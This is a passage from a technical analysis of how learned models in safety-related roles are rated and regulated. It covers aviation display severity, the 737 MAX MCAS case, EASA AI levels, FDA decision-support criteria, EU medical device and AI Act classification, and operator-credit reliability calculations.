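A display can fail by going blank or by showing false information. The matrix treats both as one event, but civil aviation rates them separately, as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic.

The standard example is the attitude display, which shows whether the aircraft is banking, climbing or descending. Pilots have to rely on it in cloud, where they cannot see the horizon. If both pilots' main displays go blank, the pilots know that something is wrong and can use the standby instrument. But if both displays show the same false bank angle, the pilots may roll the aircraft to correct a bank that does not exist. AMC 25-11, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance on electronic flight displays, therefore rates misleading attitude information on both main displays as catastrophic. It gives a lower rating to the loss of both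 when the standby instrument still works, but rates the loss of every attitude display, including the standby, as catastrophic.

A blank display therefore does less harm only if someone notices that it is blank and has an alternative. A miss in arrangement B fails the first condition because the model is also silent during a normal batch, so a miss is a form of misleading information.

The loss of the model's computer is easier to handle. A simple timer can detect that the computer has stopped sending a regular signal and alert the operator to stop the batch. The timer cannot detect a miss, because the computer keeps sending its signal. An assessor should rate the two events separately and not use good protection against the loss of the computer as evidence of protection against misses.

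The distinction also applies to the set-points in arrangement D. If the model proposes nothing, the reactor keeps its present set-points, which may or may not remain safe. If the model proposes a feed rate that is too high, an operator who follows it moves the reactor towards a runaway. Adding a confidence figure helps only if the figure falls when the model is wrong, because a high figure beside a bad set-point makes the proposal more misleading.

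### The Boeing 737 MAX and the assumed pilot response

MIL-STD-882E excludes the operator from the severity rating. In civil aviation, the rating takes into account what the crew can do about a failure, so an optimistic assumption about pilots can lower the severity rating. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known example, although the software involved was a conventional program with explicit rules rather than a learned model.

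The program was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. It relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors for this angle, so a single faulty sensor could activate it during normal flight.

Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the movement, counter it with the controls and, if necessary, use an existing procedure to switch off the electric motor that moved the tail. A major failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, whereas a catastrophic one must be rarer than about once in 1 billion. The assumption therefore allowed a failure rate up to 10,000 times higher. A catastrophic rating would also have made it very hard to justify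 relying on a single sensor.

Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the movement of the tail, not the faulty sensor that could cause it. In a real flight, the same sensor would also set off a stall warning that shakes the pilot's control column, along with alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. Pilots in service would therefore have several problems to solve at once instead of the one in the simulator, with no clear indication that they had the same cause.

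Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both accidents, a false sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The crew that flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash had the same fault and landed safely. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) compared all three flights and found that the pilots' responses differed from one another and from the response that Boeing had assumed.

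In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator. One was to require Boeing to re-examine every 737 MAX safety assessment that assumed an immediate and correct response from pilots, this time considering all the alerts that a failure could produce. The NTSB recommended the same check for other types of transport aircraft. It also asked the regulator to develop better methods for testing assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures, as well as design standards for tools that help crews identify the most important problem.

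MCAS had direct influence on the aircraft, so the case is not evidence about how well people judge a model's advice. It is relevant because the "major" rating depended on an assumption about the pilots that the rating did not show. Anyone who read only the rating could not tell how severe the failure would be if the pilots responded late or wrongly.

The remedy is to rate the severity twice, first assuming no human response and then assuming the expected one, and to record the evidence for the difference. This would help with the aircraft braking system that Pai analyses. Loss of its crew alert is rated minor on the assumption that the pilots will see the signs themselves, but fog could make the signs harder for both the camera and the pilots to see at the same time.

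### EASA's levels for AI in aviation

EASA has developed a separate scale for AI, based on how the system shares work with a person. It set out levels 1A to 3B in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation regulators, EASA (2026) also lists a level 0 for systems that gather and analyse information with no user interaction or link to a decision.

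| Level | What the AI adds | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Augments what the person can perceive or work out | Takes every decision and action |
| 1B | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Takes every decision and action |
| 2A | Cooperates, and can select and carry out actions automatically | Directs and oversees the system, and can override it at any time |
| 2B | Collaborates with the person on a shared task, and can also act automatically | The same as at 2A |
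| 3A | Has full authority to decide and act | Monitors remotely as a safeguard |
| 3B | Has full authority to decide and act | Nothing during the operation |

The person remains accountable for the operation at levels 1 and 2. At level 2A the system helps with the person's own task, whereas at level 2B the two work towards a common goal and can divide the work differently as the situation changes. At level 3 the AI takes over the authority to decide, and EASA expects that it will need to reconsider who is accountable.

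EASA uses an assurance level in addition to the AI level, because the AI level does not measure how dangerous an error would be. A model that produces the attitude display belongs at AI level 1, because the pilots take every action, but a false display can still be catastrophic. The assurance level depends on how critical the function is, and for equipment on an aircraft the most demanding level is A. Together, the two levels determine how much of EASA's guidance a developer must follow.

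EASA also limits how critical a learned model's function can be. For now, it will accept models trained on labelled examples only if they need neither of the two highest assurance levels, A and B. For models that find patterns in unlabelled data, it will accept only level D. EASA sets these limits because it does not yet have accepted ways to meet some of its objectives for more critical uses. A catastrophic failure usually calls for level A, so the limit rules out using a learned model to drive both main attitude displays, even though the pilots remain in charge.

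EASA also does not allow developers to reduce the assurance level of items inside the AI part of a system. In conventional aircraft design, developers can sometimes assign lower levels to two independent items that protect against each other's failures. The restriction is reasonable because two learned models may share training data and fail on the same inputs. It leaves open how much credit developers could claim for a conventional backup outside the AI part.

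The limit on assurance levels is only as reliable as the severity rating it depends on. A failure rated major usually calls for level C, which EASA would accept for a model trained on labelled examples. If a manufacturer built a function like MCAS from such a model and made the same assumption about pilots, the limit would not exclude the function.

EASA warns in the conference paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The person needs a workable role, with suitable training, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover from its errors. According to the paper, a tool that aviation organisations use in their work may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. The same principle would help with operational displays, because the required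 assurance would depend on what the person verifies rather than on their mere presence.

These levels are not yet part of binding rules. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA also planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*), but had not yet published it at the time of the AVweb article.

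EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August (EASA, 2026). It extends the guidance to level 3, including operations in which the person is remote or absent, and to further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. NPA 2025-07 responds to the European Union's AI Act, and EASA intends the NPA's specifications to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

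## Where the law separates informing a decision from making it

MIL-STD-882E and EASA's guidance determine how much work a developer must put into a model. The law also determines whether a regulator or an independent body must examine the model before anyone may use it. Under US medical law, a model may fall outside regulation altogether if a person can check its advice. Under most of the European rules, the presence of such a person makes little or no difference to the model's legal class.

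Suppose a hospital uses a learned model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. Every hour the model reads each patient's pulse, blood pressure, temperature and laboratory results, and it alerts a nurse when sepsis looks likely. A doctor then examines the patient and decides on treatment. The model is on the alarm route, like the one in the reactor's arrangement B.

### The four US criteria

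In the United States, software intended for diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Congress exempted some decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, as the law firm commentary Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. To qualify, according to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, the software must meet all four of these criteria:

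1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

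Criteria 1 and 2 concern the software's input. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a continuous glucose monitor's readings form a pattern, and software that analyses a pattern remains a device. FDA accepts that the two lie on a continuum. In one of its examples, hourly readings of pulse and blood oxygen count as a pattern even if the software takes them from the patient's record.

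Criterion 3 rules out software for patients and software that replaces or directs a professional's judgement. Software that gives a ranked list of treatments can meet the criterion, but software that gives a specific diagnosis does not.

Criterion 4 matters most here because it depends on what the professional can check. FDA recommends that the developer give the professional four kinds of information: the intended use and patients, the data the software needs, how the developer built and tested the algorithm, and anything missing or unexpected in this patient's data. The guidance includes machine learning among the possible methods, so a learned model can qualify. But FDA also wants the professional to see how the software's logic applied to the individual patient, which is difficult if the model's calculations have no simple explanation.

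One of FDA's examples shows how strict the criterion can be. A program trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The decision is not urgent, and the users have the time and training to assess the studies behind the advice. The program is still a device, despite its large training set, because users cannot tell which information it takes from the record, whether the training and test data were independent, or which variables influenced the advice.

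If the sepsis model misses a case, it makes no recommendation for anyone to review. FDA defines automation bias as people's tendency to over-rely on an automated system's suggestion, and it includes cases in which they fail to act because nothing prompted them. But the information FDA recommends providing can help with a miss only in a general way, for example by warning doctors that the developer never tested the model on patients with weak immune systems.

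### What FDA changed in January 2026

FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a corrected version on 29 January. The changes concern criteria 3 and 4.

| Matter | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single specific recommendation | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails criterion 3, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other criterion |
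| Time-critical decisions | Fail criterion 3 | Fail criterion 4 |
| Automation bias | Considered under criterion 3 | Considered under criterion 4 |

Under FDA's 2022 approach, the more specific the software's output, the more likely the agency was to conclude that the software replaced the professional's judgement, according to C&M Health Law's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022). A doctor can compare the alternatives on a list but can only accept or reject a single answer.

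FDA now exercises enforcement discretion over software that gives a single answer. The software may still legally be a device, but FDA chooses not to enforce the device requirements against it. Because the guidance does not bind the agency, a manufacturer who relies on this policy has less protection than one whose software meets all four criteria.

The policy does not cover urgent decisions. It covers a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but FDA will regulate the same program if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. Similarly, the policy covers a program that chooses a care pathway for chronic back pain, but not one that does so for back pain after an accident.

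Commentators disagree about how far the revision goes. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* argues that FDA widened the exemption when it dropped automation and urgency from its discussion of criterion 3. The exemption is wider for software that gives a single recommendation for a non-urgent decision. Software for urgent decisions is still not exempt, because it must meet every criterion and FDA does not expect professionals to have time for an independent review. The correction of 29 January removed the remaining references to urgency from the discussion of criterion 3, although many of FDA's examples still cite "Criterion 3 or 4" for urgent decisions.

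Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought it too strict and argued that FDA had added conditions not in the statute. One weakness of the revision is that it does not define "clinically appropriate", as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) observes. FDA also issued it without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider unusual for changes of this size.

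The missing definition matters for learned models. In one example, FDA accepts a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". If the model itself makes that judgement, a confident error removes the alternatives that might have led the doctor to notice the mistake. A developer should therefore justify the single option from clinical guidelines or other evidence outside the model.

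### Rule 11 and the international grid

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has no equivalent of criterion 4. Software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, even if a doctor can easily check the basis for its output. Rule 11 of Annex VIII then sets its risk class, from I (lowest) to III (highest).

Under Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration in someone's health. Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital parameters whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I. For class IIa and above, the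 assessment must involve a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority.

Rule 11 therefore resembles the severity scale in MIL-STD-882E. It classifies software by the harm that could follow from a decision, and the class is no lower when a doctor makes that decision.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a framework in 2014 that does take account of the person. FDA's guidance still refers developers to it. The framework combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with the significance of the software's information, for which it has three levels:

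- **Treat or diagnose:** someone will act on the information immediately or soon.
- **Drive clinical management:** the information guides the next test or treatment, for example by identifying early signs of a disease.
- **Inform clinical management:** the information adds to what the doctor knows and does not trigger an action in the near term.

The table gives the IMDRF category, with the matching European class in brackets. Category IV has the greatest impact. The matches come from the guidance on Rule 11 by the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national experts.

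| Patient's condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive | Inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV (class III) | III (class IIb) | II (class IIa) |
| Serious | III (class IIb) | II (class IIa) | I (class IIa) |
| Non-serious | II (class IIa) | I (class IIa) | I (class IIa) |

Moving from "treat or diagnose" to "inform" lowers the IMDRF category by up to two steps. In Europe it can lower the class, but never below IIa, so the manufacturer still has to involve a notified body.

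The sepsis model's class can depend heavily on the middle column. Sepsis is a critical condition. If the alert only leads a doctor to examine the patient, the model drives clinical management and belongs in class IIb. If nurses start antibiotics as soon as it sounds, the alert is closer to "treat or diagnose" and class III. The wording of Rule 11 points to class III in both cases, because a wrong decision about sepsis may cause death. Class IIb is defensible only if the doctor's examination is a real check. A manufacturer who claims class IIb should describe what the doctor checks between the alert and the treatment, and should assume that a patient who triggers no alert may get no such check.

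In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the Medical Device Regulation, including Rule 11. Manufacturers must keep using the existing rule to classify devices until an amendment has been adopted and applies.

### Safety components under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a separate classification. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by one of the EU product laws in the Act's Annex I and must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. These laws cover medical devices, lifts and pressure equipment, among other products. The sepsis model is itself a medical device, so nobody needs to decide whether it is a safety component. The reactor's model can't be classified until someone decides whether it is one.

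Article 3(14) defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition in July 2026. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. The component does not have to act automatically, so the definition can include a model that only raises an alarm.

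The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) support this reading. They list monitoring and detecting dangerous situations among the safety functions. They also count false negatives as failures and treat a product that remains in an unsafe state as a danger. A missed runaway is a false negative that leaves the product in an unsafe state. In one example close to arrangement A, an AI system for pressure equipment predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown.

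The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). The draft is not binding, and it quotes the pre-Omnibus definition. But the sentence the Omnibus added matches the draft's explanation of a safety function, so this part of the draft should still be a reliable guide.

The Omnibus also added paragraphs 1a and 1b to Article 6. Paragraph 1a excludes systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects of user assistance" or for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency and similar purposes. The reactor alarm does not qualify, even if it only assists its user, because a warning of a runaway is plainly about safety. Paragraph 1b reverses the exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose.

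A recital in the Omnibus is slightly more favourable to the supplier. It excludes systems intended solely for "user assistance" and attaches the words "non-safety related" only to quality control. Recitals can help interpret a regulation but cannot override its articles, so a supplier should not rely on the looser wording.

The intended purpose depends largely on the provider's documents. Under the draft guidelines, these include the instructions, technical documentation and sales material, and a disclaimer is not enough to exclude a high-risk use that the rest of the material promotes. According to the European Commission, a later user who changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk can become subject to the provider's obligations. If the reactor's owner bought a general forecasting tool and turned it into a runaway alarm, the owner could become its provider.

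### The reactor under Article 6(1)

Under the AI Act, the model is a safety component in arrangements A, B and C because its purpose in each is to prevent a runaway. In arrangement C, the model's index under the looser reading of MIL-STD-882E improves to 3 if the owner takes no operator credit for the alarm. Its classification under the AI Act stays the same, because neither the independent shutdown nor the owner's choice about credit changes the alarm's purpose.

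The model in arrangement D is also a safety component if the supplier intends its set-points to prevent runaways. If the supplier sells it to increase yield, its intended purpose is not safety, and the assessor has to consider what happens when it fails. The European Commission gives the similar example of an AI system that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. Efficiency is not a safety function, but the system is still a safety component if its failure could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. The model in arrangement D would likewise be a safety component if its failure could lead to a feed rate that starts a runaway. The operator's approval might be relevant to whether a failure endangers anyone, but only if the operator can recognise a dangerous set-point.

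A safety component is high-risk only if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Whether the reactor needs one depends on its category under the EU's pressure equipment rules. The high-risk classification also assumes that the model comes as part of the regulated equipment. Those rules do not cover assembly on site under the user's responsibility, so a model that the owner adds to such a plant may fall outside Article 6(1), even though an identical model from the reactor's manufacturer would not.

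For some products, the law lets a manufacturer skip third-party assessment by following harmonised standards, which are European standards that give a presumption of compliance. The draft guidelines would still classify the AI in some of these products as high-risk. The European Parliament and Council confirmed that this classification does not remove the manufacturer's option to skip third-party assessment, provided that the harmonised standards also cover the AI Act's requirements.

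The high-risk requirements for Article 6(1) systems apply from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus postponed them by a year because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready.

### The exemption for minor influence

Annex III of the AI Act contains a second list of high-risk systems, which covers uses such as recruitment, emergency triage and the safety of water, gas and electricity supplies. The requirements for these systems apply from 2 December 2027. The exemption in Article 6(3) can apply only to systems on this list, and it comes closest to FDA's distinction between informing and deciding.

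The exemption is for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including because they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
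- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. A provider who uses the exemption has to document the reasons before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept both duties.

The condition on preparatory tasks is the easiest to interpret too broadly. Suppose a water company installs a model that suppresses unimportant alarms. The model is on the filtering route, and its influence on the alarms it suppresses is about as material as possible because the operators never see them. The supplier could still describe the model's task as preparation for the operators' decisions. A supplier who claims the exemption should have to show what happens to the cases that nobody sees.

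Neither the reactor's model nor the sepsis model can be exempted from Article 6(1) in this way. If the hospital used the sepsis model for emergency triage, the model might also fall under Annex III, but an exemption there would not remove its high-risk status as a medical device.

### Learned safety components in machinery

The Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027, has its own rule for learned models. Part A of its Annex I lists safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. Manufacturers of these components must use a notified body even if they follow harmonised standards. The regulation defines a safety function as a protective measure that reduces a risk and whose failure could increase it. As in the AI Act, the definition is not limited to automatic functions.

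The word "self-evolving" is harder to apply. It most naturally describes a model that keeps learning in service, but engineers usually fix a model's parameters before installing it. A manufacturer could argue that a fixed model is not self-evolving. However, a fixed model can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, which is presumably one of the dangers the rule addresses. Until a regulator or court settles the point, it is safer to involve a notified body for both kinds.

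The European Parliament and Council also moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, alongside civil aviation, the field EASA's AI levels cover. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in that section. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. From January 2027 until then, a learned safety component may have to be assessed by a notified body before the AI-specific requirements are final.

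### Where the sepsis tool's two classifications part

The FDA lists sepsis alarms as devices. They fail criterion 3 or 4 because they give a specific output for a time-critical decision. The hospital's model probably fails criterion 1 as well, since its hourly readings form a pattern. European law also regulates the model, though for different reasons. The model is in class IIb or III and counts as high-risk under the AI Act.

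They disagree about less urgent advice. Suppose the developer also sells a planning tool that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis in the 90 days after an operation. It uses age, diagnoses and individual laboratory results, and it shows the doctor the studies behind the estimate and the factors that raised it.

| Test | Hourly sepsis alarm | 90-day risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| FDA criteria | Device | Possibly within FDA's enforcement discretion |
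| Rule 11 | Class IIb or III | At least class IIa |
| AI Act | High-risk | High-risk |

This tool is similar to one of FDA's examples of enforcement discretion, a program that estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. If the doctor can review the basis of the estimate, the developer may be able to sell the tool without FDA's review. In Europe, a notified body must still assess the tool because it informs decisions about treatment, and this requirement makes it high-risk under the AI Act.

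The US approach relies on doctors doing the review that the software makes possible. If a busy clinic accepts every estimate, the model's estimates effectively become the decisions, and no regulator will have examined the model. The European approach does not rely on that review, but it requires an outside assessment even for a tool that doctors do check, and the cost may keep some useful tools off the market.

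### Can people do what Article 14 expects?

Once a system is classified as high-risk, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires its provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The design must enable the overseer to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. It must also enable the overseer to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations. The organisation using the system must assign competent people to oversee it. The Omnibus left Article 14 unchanged.

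None of these duties requires the overseer to catch a minimum number of errors. In arrangement B, an operator trained about automation bias would still have no way to detect a miss.

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, makes a broader version of this objection. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by algorithms, some require that a person be able to override the output, and some call for "meaningful" human involvement, often supported by explanations. Green concludes from the experimental evidence that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies therefore do harm, because they make faulty algorithms look acceptable and shift blame for errors to front-line staff.

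He would reverse the burden of proof. An agency that wants to use an algorithm should first have to justify using one at all, and then provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public should be able to review that justification before the agency goes ahead.

Lawmakers have reasons to keep oversight rules despite this criticism. The AI Act's recitals tie human oversight to dignity and personal autonomy, and people affected by a decision may deserve to have someone answerable for it, even if the overseer catches few errors. The Act also has separate requirements for accuracy, robustness and risk management, so it does not rely on Article 14 alone. In the United States, Congress wrote independent review into the statute, and FDA cannot remove it through guidance. There is also pressure to regulate less. FDA's commissioner, quoted by Gonzalez and Newberger, presented the January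 revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

These are good reasons to give a person the authority to intervene, but they do not show that the person reduces the risk, and an engineer needs to know that before taking operator credit. Green's survey concerned government decisions about people, and an operator with an independent gauge may do much better than an official with a risk score. That possibility is a reason to require the evidence Green asks for in each installation, and requiring it is compatible with keeping Article 14.

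FDA already accepts part of his argument when it refuses to assume that a hurried professional can review a recommendation. It cites only one source, a 2004 conference paper, for its claim that urgency increases automation bias. FDA also notes that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their software meets criterion 4. Such a test would be more informative if it included some wrong recommendations, because professionals can understand the basis of correct advice and still fail to notice a mistake.

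## Calculating how much risk reduction an operator provides

To take operator credit, an engineer has to calculate how much the operator reduces risk. The result depends on the operator's reliability and place in the system. On the alarm route, the reactor is safe only if the model and the operator both work, whereas on the approval route, a dangerous change goes through only if both fail.

The reactor figures below are invented to show the method. Suppose a runaway begins once in ten years, or 0.1 demands a year, and the owner will tolerate one accident in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year. The safeguards together must then reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000. Suppose also that the model misses 5% of runaways and the operator fails to act on 10% of alarms.

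### Why the alarm route adds failures together

In arrangement A, where the model shuts the reactor down itself, an accident happens whenever the model misses a runaway. The rate is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 a year, or one accident in 200 years.

In arrangement B, a runaway can get past the safeguard in two ways. Either the model misses it, or the model detects it and the operator fails to act on the alarm. Both cannot happen in the same runaway, so their probabilities add:

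$$f = \lambda\,[\,m + (1-m)\,h\,]$$

Here $f$ is the number of accidents a year, $\lambda$ the number of demands a year, $m$ the chance that the model misses a runaway and $h$ the chance that the operator fails to act on an alarm. For the reactor this gives 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.0145 accidents a year, or one in 69 years. This is nearly three times the accident rate without an operator between the model and the valve.

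Reliability engineers call this a series structure, because every part has to work. A real alarm function has more than two parts. According to *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), it includes the sensors, the alarm itself, the operator's response and the equipment the operator uses to respond. Each part adds failures. If the shutdown valve stuck on 1 demand in 100, for example, the rate in A would rise from 0.005 to about 0.006 a year. The reactor figures leave out these additional parts, so they make both arrangements look safer than they are.

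An owner might object that experienced operators notice trouble without an alarm. The operator in B has no source of information that would allow this, but the owner could install one. If $d$ is the share of the model's misses that the operator then notices unaided, the formula becomes

$$f = \lambda\,[\,m(1-d) + (1-m)\,h\,]$$

Even if the operator noticed every runaway the model missed, B would have 0.0095 accidents a year, almost twice the rate in A. The model misses 5 runaways in 100, but the operator fails to act on the alarms for another 9.5. If the operator failed to act on only 1% of alarms, B would match A's accident rate once the operator noticed 19% of the model's misses. The extra gauge would be more useful in A, where an operator could watch it and press the button after a miss but could not prevent a shutdown that the model had already triggered.

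### How advice comes to carry safety credit

Arrangement C adds an independent shutdown behind the operator. An accident now requires both the alarm route and the shutdown to fail. If the shutdown fails on 0.5% of demands, the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.145 × 0.005 = 0.0000725 a year, which meets the target.

Without the alarm, the shutdown alone would leave a rate of 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year, five times what the owner will tolerate. The plant is within its target only because operators respond to the alarm, even if the owner describes it as advice or the control room treats it as a convenience. With these figures, the owner must take operator credit, and the model in C belongs in the category that gets index 1 under MIL-STD-882E.

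The result is also fragile. It assumes that the operator fails to act on 10% of alarms. If that figure exceeded about 16%, the alarm route would fail on more than 20% of runaways and the target would not be met.

Multiplying the two failure probabilities also assumes that nothing disables the alarm and the shutdown together. A power cut or a pocket of cold liquid around both temperature sensors might do so. C misses its target if such events defeat both safeguards in more than about 1 runaway in 3,600. HSE's *Control systems*, a guidance document for major hazard sites, asks engineers to look for these common causes in shared power supplies, wiring, surroundings, maintenance and staff.

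The owner could remove both weaknesses by improving the shutdown. If the shutdown failed on 0.1% of demands instead of 0.5%, it would by itself reduce accidents to 0.0001 a year, and the plant would no longer need credit for the alarm.

### Why the approval route multiplies them

Arrangement D has a different structure. For a dangerous set-point to reach the reactor, the model must propose it and the operator must accept it:

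$$f = N\,q\,\Pr(\text{accept}\mid\text{dangerous})$$

$N$ is the number of proposals a year and $q$ is the share that are dangerous. The vertical bar means "given that", so the last term is the chance that the operator accepts a proposal given that it is dangerous.

Suppose the model makes 2,000 proposals a year and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. The operator sees two dangerous proposals a year. An operator who misses 5% of them lets through 0.1 a year, or one every ten years.

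The condition after the bar is easy to overlook. A plant's records will show how often operators accept proposals in general, and the share should be close to 100%, because 999 proposals in 1,000 are sound. That share is almost useless for estimating the two probabilities that matter, because an operator who checks every set-point carefully and one who clicks "accept" without reading would produce nearly the same record.

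If every dangerous set-point the operator accepts starts a runaway, the model would cause 0.1 runaways a year, as many as all other causes combined, and so double the demand on a conventional shutdown. With a shutdown that fails on 0.5% of demands, the accident rate would rise from 0.0005 to 0.001 a year. To bring the rate back to 0.0005, the model's good set-points would have to prevent as many runaways as its bad ones cause.

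### Dependence between the model's error and the operator's

The 5% applies to an operator who judges each set-point independently, which few operators will do. As with the hydrogen forecast, one faulty sensor can mislead both the model and the operator. The model's proposal can also sway the operator, because it arrives before the operator has worked out an answer.

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem when they estimated how often one worker catches another's mistake. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, describe one person performing a task and a second checking it. If the two were independent and equally accurate, the probability that both err would be the square of one person's error probability. Swain and Guttmann call that situation "most unusual", but they also think the checker is unlikely to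 miss every error. The probability that both err therefore normally lies between that square and the first person's error probability.

Their method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), has five levels of dependence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five are cases of one formula:

$$\Pr(\text{second fails}\mid\text{first failed}) = a + (1-a)\,k$$

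$k$ is the chance that the second person would fail independently, and $a$ is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. With $k$ at 5% and two dangerous proposals a year, the levels give these results for arrangement D:

| Dependence | Degree $a$ | THERP formula | Chance of accepting a dangerous proposal | Dangerous set-points let through a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | $k$ | 5% | 0.10 |
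| Low | 1/20 | $(1+19k)/20$ | 9.8% | 0.20 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | $(1+6k)/7$ | 18.6% | 0.37 |
| High | 1/2 | $(1+k)/2$ | 52.5% | 1.05 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% | 2.00 |

At high dependence, the operator lets through more than ten times as many dangerous set-points as a calculation that assumes independence predicts. With the other causes included, the shutdown would face 1.15 demands a year. HSE sets the boundary between low and high demand at one a year, so a shutdown chosen for low demand would now be in the high-demand class, which engineers rate by dangerous failures per hour, even though the device itself had not changed.

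Applying these formulas to a model and a person is an analogy, because THERP deals with successive human actions and nobody derived its constants from people who review a model's output. The true dependence could be lower, because a model does not share the operator's fatigue or stress, or higher, because the operator sees the model's answer first and may have found it correct hundreds of times. The formulas are useful for checking how much the calculated result depends on assuming independence, and in this case the result changes by a factor of ten.

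The constants are poorly supported even when humans perform both actions. Yang and Park report that the constants had no documented technical basis and that the handbook recommended revising them, but analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park's preliminary estimates come from student operators who raised a simulated nuclear reactor from 2% to 50% power. For eight example pairs of actions, the estimated dependence ranged from about 20% to 100%.

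Those estimates are probably too high, because each example is a pair of actions where at least one student failed both. One of the 100% values comes from a single student out of 16. Even with the lowest estimate, 0.48 dangerous set-points a year would get through in arrangement D, nearly five times the figure for independent failures.

The 5% itself is also open to doubt. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) collects figures from earlier work in which crews in simulators of digital nuclear control rooms corrected only 65 of 251 errors. Those crews, however, were checking themselves and one another.

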